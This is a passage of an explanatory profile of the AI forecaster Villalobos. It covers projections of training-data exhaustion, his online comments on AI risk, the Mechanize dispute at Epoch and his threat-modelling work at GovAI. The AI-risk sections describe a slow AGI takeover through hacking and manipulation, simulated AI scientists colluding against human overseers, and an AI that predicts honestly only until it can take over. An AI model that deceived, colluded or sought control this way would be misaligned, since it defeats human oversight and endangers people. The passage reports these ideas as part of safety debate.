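Some changes shrink the supply. Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues studied the best and most-used web sources in three large datasets and found that website owners had closed off less than 3% of this text to web crawlers in 2023, but 20% to 33% in 2024. Losing a third of the whole stock would bring the date forward by only about six months, although these restrictions affect some of the best text. AI-written pages also dilute the web. *Model Collapse* (2026), a post on the AI-critical blog The AI Downside, cites a Pew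 finding that over a third of the pages put online since ChatGPT came out seem to be at least partly AI-written.

### The record so far

In 2022, the team projected demand for high-quality text well but underestimated the usable supply. They forecast that training datasets would outgrow the stock of such text in 2024. Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, already more than the team's estimate of all high-quality text. But developers did not run out, because filtered web text was better and more plentiful than the team had assumed.

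The period covered by the 2024 forecast has only just begun. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, both released in April 2025. Qwen3's dataset is about an eighth of the effective stock, though the comparison is rough because the stock figure includes repeated training on the same text. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this may be a mistake, because it lists only 23 trillion for a smaller model released on the same day. If datasets grew 2.2-fold a year from 36 trillion tokens, they would reach 400 trillion in spring 2028. At the 3.7-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured for language datasets, they would reach it in early 2027.

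Disclosed datasets from 2026 do not show such growth. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a dataset of about 12.5 trillion tokens, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports one of about 10.6 trillion. However, both models come from smaller developers, and the leading companies rarely publish their dataset sizes.

Compute is slightly behind the team's schedule. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Reaching 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take 50 times as much compute, or almost two and a half years of fivefold yearly growth, which points to early 2029. The hundredfold overtraining scenario, which projected that the stock would run out in 2025, looks wrong so far, since no dataset on Epoch AI's list is as large as the stock.

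Elon Musk claimed in January 2025 that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" the year before. Published dataset sizes do not support that, but a company could still run short of its best text long before it runs out of text altogether. In SAP's *GenAI*, Villalobos noted that OpenAI researchers had described data as a tighter constraint than compute for GPT-4.5. He also mentioned small, high-quality, untapped sources, such as digitised library documents. By July 2026, AI companies were buying old books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are snapping up old books in bulk").

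The team expected developers to adopt other sources before human text ran out, and that prediction has held up well. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mixture of natural text, reworked web pages, and problems and solutions generated from scratch. The Mellum2 developers found that synthetic code usefully complements real code. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic recipe. So far this favours Villalobos's view of model collapse, although these developers use synthetic data selectively rather than training repeatedly on raw output.

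*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) shows how generated text can stretch a limited supply. The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text, each with a training budget of 40 billion tokens. One model made four passes over the text. For the other, the researchers added generated reasoning to the documents, so that a single pass filled the budget. The models improved at a similar pace at first, but then the first slowed or levelled off while the second kept improving, especially in mathematics. This suggests that adding reasoning works better than repeating the text, but the experiment did not test whether it works as well as new human text.

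Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and gets feedback on its answers, has weakened the link between compute and text. OpenAI emphasised this method with its o1 model in late 2024. It requires little new human writing, so a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP that uses it may need far fewer than 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos expected something similar, telling Nature that models that can think for themselves and interact with the real world would probably advance AI.

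Researchers still treat limited text as a constraint. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites Villalobos's estimate and places current training between two extremes, one where only compute is scarce and one where only data is. Spending suggests that compute is still scarcer than data. Villalobos's team wrote in 2024 that AI companies spent far more on compute than on data, and that they would expect the reverse if data became the bottleneck. Yao Yi'an reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场* (2026) that Snorkel AI, which sells training data, tripled its valuation in a year to more than $3.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre cost about ten times that amount to build.

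## What has he said about AI risk, and what does he do now?

Villalobos's papers are mostly about how fast AI is advancing. He gave his views on how dangerous it might be in comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, most of them written in 2022. These comments are informal, mostly replies to other users, and he may think differently now. His LessWrong profile lists his comments in order but without dates, and those on AI takeover come shortly before Epoch's launch in June 2022.

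### Forecasting a catastrophe

In an early note, Villalobos discussed how to forecast existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Some people use the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that something has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Villalobos accepted that the rule works well on average for single forecasts about many different things, but argued that a forecaster who keeps applying it to the same danger grows steadily more confident that the danger is far off, until it arrives.

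He imagined a catastrophe that people can prevent only by acting in the ten years before it, and supposed that they have the resources to act only once. He compared a forecaster who follows the Lindy rule with one who always predicts catastrophe within ten years and so acts at once. When Villalobos simulated catastrophes at random dates within a century, the second forecaster prevented the catastrophe more than twice as often.

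A direct calculation supports this result. If both forecasters start at a random moment before the catastrophe, the alarmist succeeds about 33% of the time and the Lindy forecaster about 14%. Villalobos also reported a 26-fold advantage when the date could fall anywhere within a million years, but the same calculation gives only about a ninefold advantage. His example assumes that a catastrophe will happen, so it leaves out the downside of preparing for one that never does.

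### Takeover without exotic technology

Several of his comments are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An "unaligned" AGI has goals that conflict with what people want. Some stories about such a system seizing power depend on nanobots, hypothetical microscopic robots, and sceptics take this as a sign that the danger is far-fetched.

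Villalobos thought slow takeovers were easier to imagine than fast ones. He pointed out that human dictators often gain control of whole countries, so a superintelligence could plausibly do the same with the world. One reader objected that people would notice, because anyone who obstructed other AI projects would come under suspicion. Villalobos conceded that "nobody would notice" went too far, but he still found it plausible that nobody would both notice in time and persuade everyone else to act together. He also did not expect people to be safe if several AGIs competed with one another, since European states fought each other constantly while dividing up Africa.

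When another user complained that the AI in one such story won only because of nanobots, Villalobos sketched a version without them. The AI would need at least a year or two, and it would need superhuman skill only at things people already do, such as hacking, manipulation, engineering and planning. This answers the objection that a takeover requires magical technology, but Villalobos did not estimate how likely one is. People would also have more chances to discover a plan that takes years.

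He was also sceptical of some proposed safeguards. One user suggested simulating many human-level scientists who would design a useful technology and check one another's work. Villalobos replied that the simulated scientists might cooperate against their human overseers, and that vetting every message between them would probably slow the work too much. He added that people would still have to build a design they could not understand without the scientists' explanations.

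Another suggestion was to train an AI to be honest by rewarding accurate predictions. He asked how anyone could tell whether the AI was predicting accurately only until it was confident it could take over. Testers who could see only its behaviour would have to trick it into believing it could take over, and this would get harder as AI became more capable.

In *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk*, a LessWrong user asked how much safer the world would be from AI if important software had almost no security flaws. The user thought this might be achievable, citing programs such as seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel.

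Villalobos agreed with earlier replies that substantial risk would remain, because an AI could still manipulate people. But he thought secure software would remove many of its options, and that "any hope of containing unaligned AGI requires vastly better cybersecurity". He would feel much better about experiments on isolated, unaligned AI if people also became immune to manipulation.

In a later comment, Villalobos recalled a 2020 session in which he had GPT-3 play someone giving an interview. The character broke down and started screaming, and he became frightened that he might be tormenting a conscious being. He thought that if anyone had intended to manipulate him at that point, he would probably have been completely vulnerable.

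### Is powerful search dangerous in itself?

His most developed argument about AI risk was a reply to *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay by the technology writer Venkatesh Rao. Rao accepted that AI brings ordinary engineering risks, such as deadlier drones and misread X-rays, but rejected the idea that it is dangerous in some special way. In his view, people who fear this take vague human traits such as "consciousness", "intentionality" and "general intelligence" and imagine "super" versions of them in machines. He called these "pseudo-traits" and considered most popular talk about them philosophical nonsense.

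Rao thought such a fear made sense only if there is something it is like to be the machine, as there presumably is for a bat, and if the machine's experience connects it to reality more richly than a person's does. He thought current AI systems failed the first condition. He also objected to inferring superintelligence from measures such as how many moves ahead a program can think, since by that standard a printed bus timetable could count as smarter than a passenger who can't memorise it.

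After someone shared Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Villalobos wrote that it raised one valid objection and recommended the discussion on LessWrong. Another user complained that the commenters there had merely asserted that Rao was wrong, and Villalobos then gave his reasons. Judging by the order of comments on his profile, he replied between Epoch's launch and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022.

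Villalobos argued that AI could be dangerous without consciousness, agency or even intelligence, because a sufficiently powerful search is dangerous by itself. Evolution has none of these traits in any ordinary sense, yet it occasionally produces viruses that disrupt human civilisation. A virus is unlikely to kill everyone, because evolution favours viruses that keep replicating. He thought that if viral evolution lacked this constraint and ran a thousand times faster, everyone would die within months.

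He then imagined a computer that uses 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ FLOP to search through designs for industrial robots. It simulates each design's effect on the world and picks the one that comes closest to achieving a chosen goal. The winning design would be extremely good at achieving that goal, which includes persuading people to build it. Villalobos thought humanity would lose some control over its future as soon as someone saw the design, much as it did when the virus that causes COVID-19 first infected a person.

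No such computer will ever exist. The exponent for GPT-3's training compute has two digits, while the one in his example has six. Villalobos acknowledged that nobody has that much computing power, then brought intelligence into the argument, defining it by how much evidence a searcher needs to find its target.

For example, a searcher with no idea where to look among about a million designs needs 20 bits of evidence, or 20 yes-or-no answers that each halve the options. One that already knows enough to narrow the field to about a thousand needs only 10. Intelligence in this sense reduces the evidence a search needs, and the definition does not refer to consciousness. Villalobos did not think the AI systems of 2022 were very intelligent by this measure. He said it was an empirical question whether deep learning could produce one that was.

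This is a good answer to Rao's first condition, because a search can produce something harmful whether or not it has experiences. It is weaker as a forecast, because an actual AI would have to learn how the world works from limited data, while the imaginary computer has a perfect simulation of the world and evolution tests its designs in the real one.

Rao disagrees with Villalobos roughly on this point. He later clarified that the difficulty is learning to navigate a world, and that more computing power does not get around it. He thought an AI that learned to do this would pose an ordinary engineering problem, at worst like "aligning" with sharks or the COVID-19 virus. Villalobos had used the same virus as an example of people losing control.

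Villalobos accepted the objection that the generative AI of the time might not be very dangerous. But Rao had conceded that AI trained to act in a physical or simulated world could be dangerous, and Villalobos expected companies to build it because the economic incentives were so strong. Developers were already training AI in the video game Minecraft. Villalobos also said he was defending a particularly "hard" version of the case for AI risk, which he associated with the most pessimistic researchers, and that other versions do depend on agency or intelligence.

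### The Mechanize dispute

In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch to found Mechanize. The company planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to teach AI agents to do people's jobs, and aimed to eventually automate the whole economy. Epoch shared the announcement on social media and wished them luck.

Many people in the AI safety community were angry. Epoch's funders included Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who both wanted to reduce AI risk. Epoch had also sought donations and staff on the Effective Altruism Forum. Critics argued that money given partly for safety had supported people who were now trying to speed AI up. One worried that researchers would no longer speak freely to forecasters who might use what they learned to start an AI company. Another asked whether Epoch should return unspent donations if its views had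 changed since it raised the money.

Defenders replied that the three founders had been open about their scepticism, and that nobody had shown they had broken a specific promise. One Epoch employee warned that a safety movement that took forecasts only from its own supporters would end up in an intellectual bubble.

Sevilla, Epoch's director, stayed. He said he took AI risk seriously and had helped start Epoch partly to get evidence about it, but had become more sceptical as AI developed more gradually than he expected. He was less worried about a violent takeover than about concentration of power and people's gradual loss of influence. He favoured somewhat faster development, partly so his family and friends could benefit, though he called his beliefs brittle. He would not accept a hundred-year delay even if it cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone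 he knew would be dead by then.

He had also explained that Epoch's managers chose not to discuss risk publicly. They disagreed about it among themselves, did not think the evidence was strong enough to write about, and did not want to alienate sceptics.

In an undated LessWrong comment, which he called a "personal view as an employee", Villalobos wrote that Epoch had always employed both people focused on safety and people with other views. He did not think its core mission had ever been explicitly about safety. He said some staff were unsure how serious the risks were, and a formal commitment to safety might have made Epoch's work look less neutral. He described the mission as raising the standard of evidence about AI so that people could make better decisions.

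His impression was that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil had been among the most sceptical of AI risk more or less from the beginning. He wrote that they had "contributed enormously" and that Epoch would have done much less valuable work without them. He said they could have left to build AI systems at any time, and he was glad they had stayed as long as they did. He also rejected the idea that Sevilla was the only person at Epoch who still took the risks seriously, writing that "at the very least I also do". He acknowledged that concern had shifted between kinds of risk, such as takeover and gradual disempowerment.

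The aims that Epoch announced at its launch fit his account of the mission, which weakens the charge of betrayal. They do less to answer critics who worried mainly about the effect on AI development, since a company can speed up a dangerous technology without anyone having broken a promise. Sevilla had accepted a similar risk in Epoch's own work. He said that projects such as FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, might speed up development, but he thought the evidence they produced justified that risk.

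### Threat modeling at GovAI

Villalobos has since moved to GovAI, which publishes research and trains people to work on AI policy. It aims to help governments, companies and other decision-makers handle the arrival of advanced AI. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in a year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Research Scholars work on GovAI's main research topics. The Research Scholar post appears to be temporary, because GovAI reports offering three former scholars "more permanent roles" as Research Fellows.

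Luca Righetti joined GovAI in early 2025 and started its threat modelling team, which John Halstead was leading by early 2026. In December 2025, Righetti published a report that shows what the team's work involves. AI companies test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon, but the scores don't measure how many people might die as a result. Righetti built a simple model to estimate that number from the scores, using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events.

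He supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or from about once in 670 years to once in a century. Righetti put the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing by the 0.85-point rise in probability gives the average size of epidemic that this implies:

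12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

The 10-point rise is an assumption, and safeguards could reduce the risk considerably. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, but all the forecasts were very uncertain.

Villalobos's earlier forecast of when training text would run out also multiplied uncertain quantities together and gave a wide range of answers. He could compare that forecast with the datasets developers later used, but attacks of this kind are so rare that there is little history to check a threat model against.

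His research on scaling is useful here because threat modelers need to know how soon a dangerous ability might arrive. Experts can be badly wrong about this, as researchers on another GovAI project found when language models had already passed capability thresholds that experts had not expected until after 2030. His work on post-training enhancements is also relevant because a model may become more dangerous after its developer has tested it.

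His GovAI profile does not specify which threats he studies. One fellow scholar works on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, according to GovAI's *Kamile Lukosiute*, and another on biological risks, according to GovAI's *Hanna Palya*. The profile also gives no start date, but he probably joined in the first half of 2026, since GovAI did not name him among its 11 new scholars for 2025 and his profile was online by June 2026. He has given no public reason for the move.

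As of August 2026, GovAI listed no publications by him. Some threat modeling is never made public. In his mentor profile for MATS, a research training programme, Luca Righetti tells applicants that the work can involve sensitive topics and that they might write memos and briefings for decision-makers instead of academic papers.
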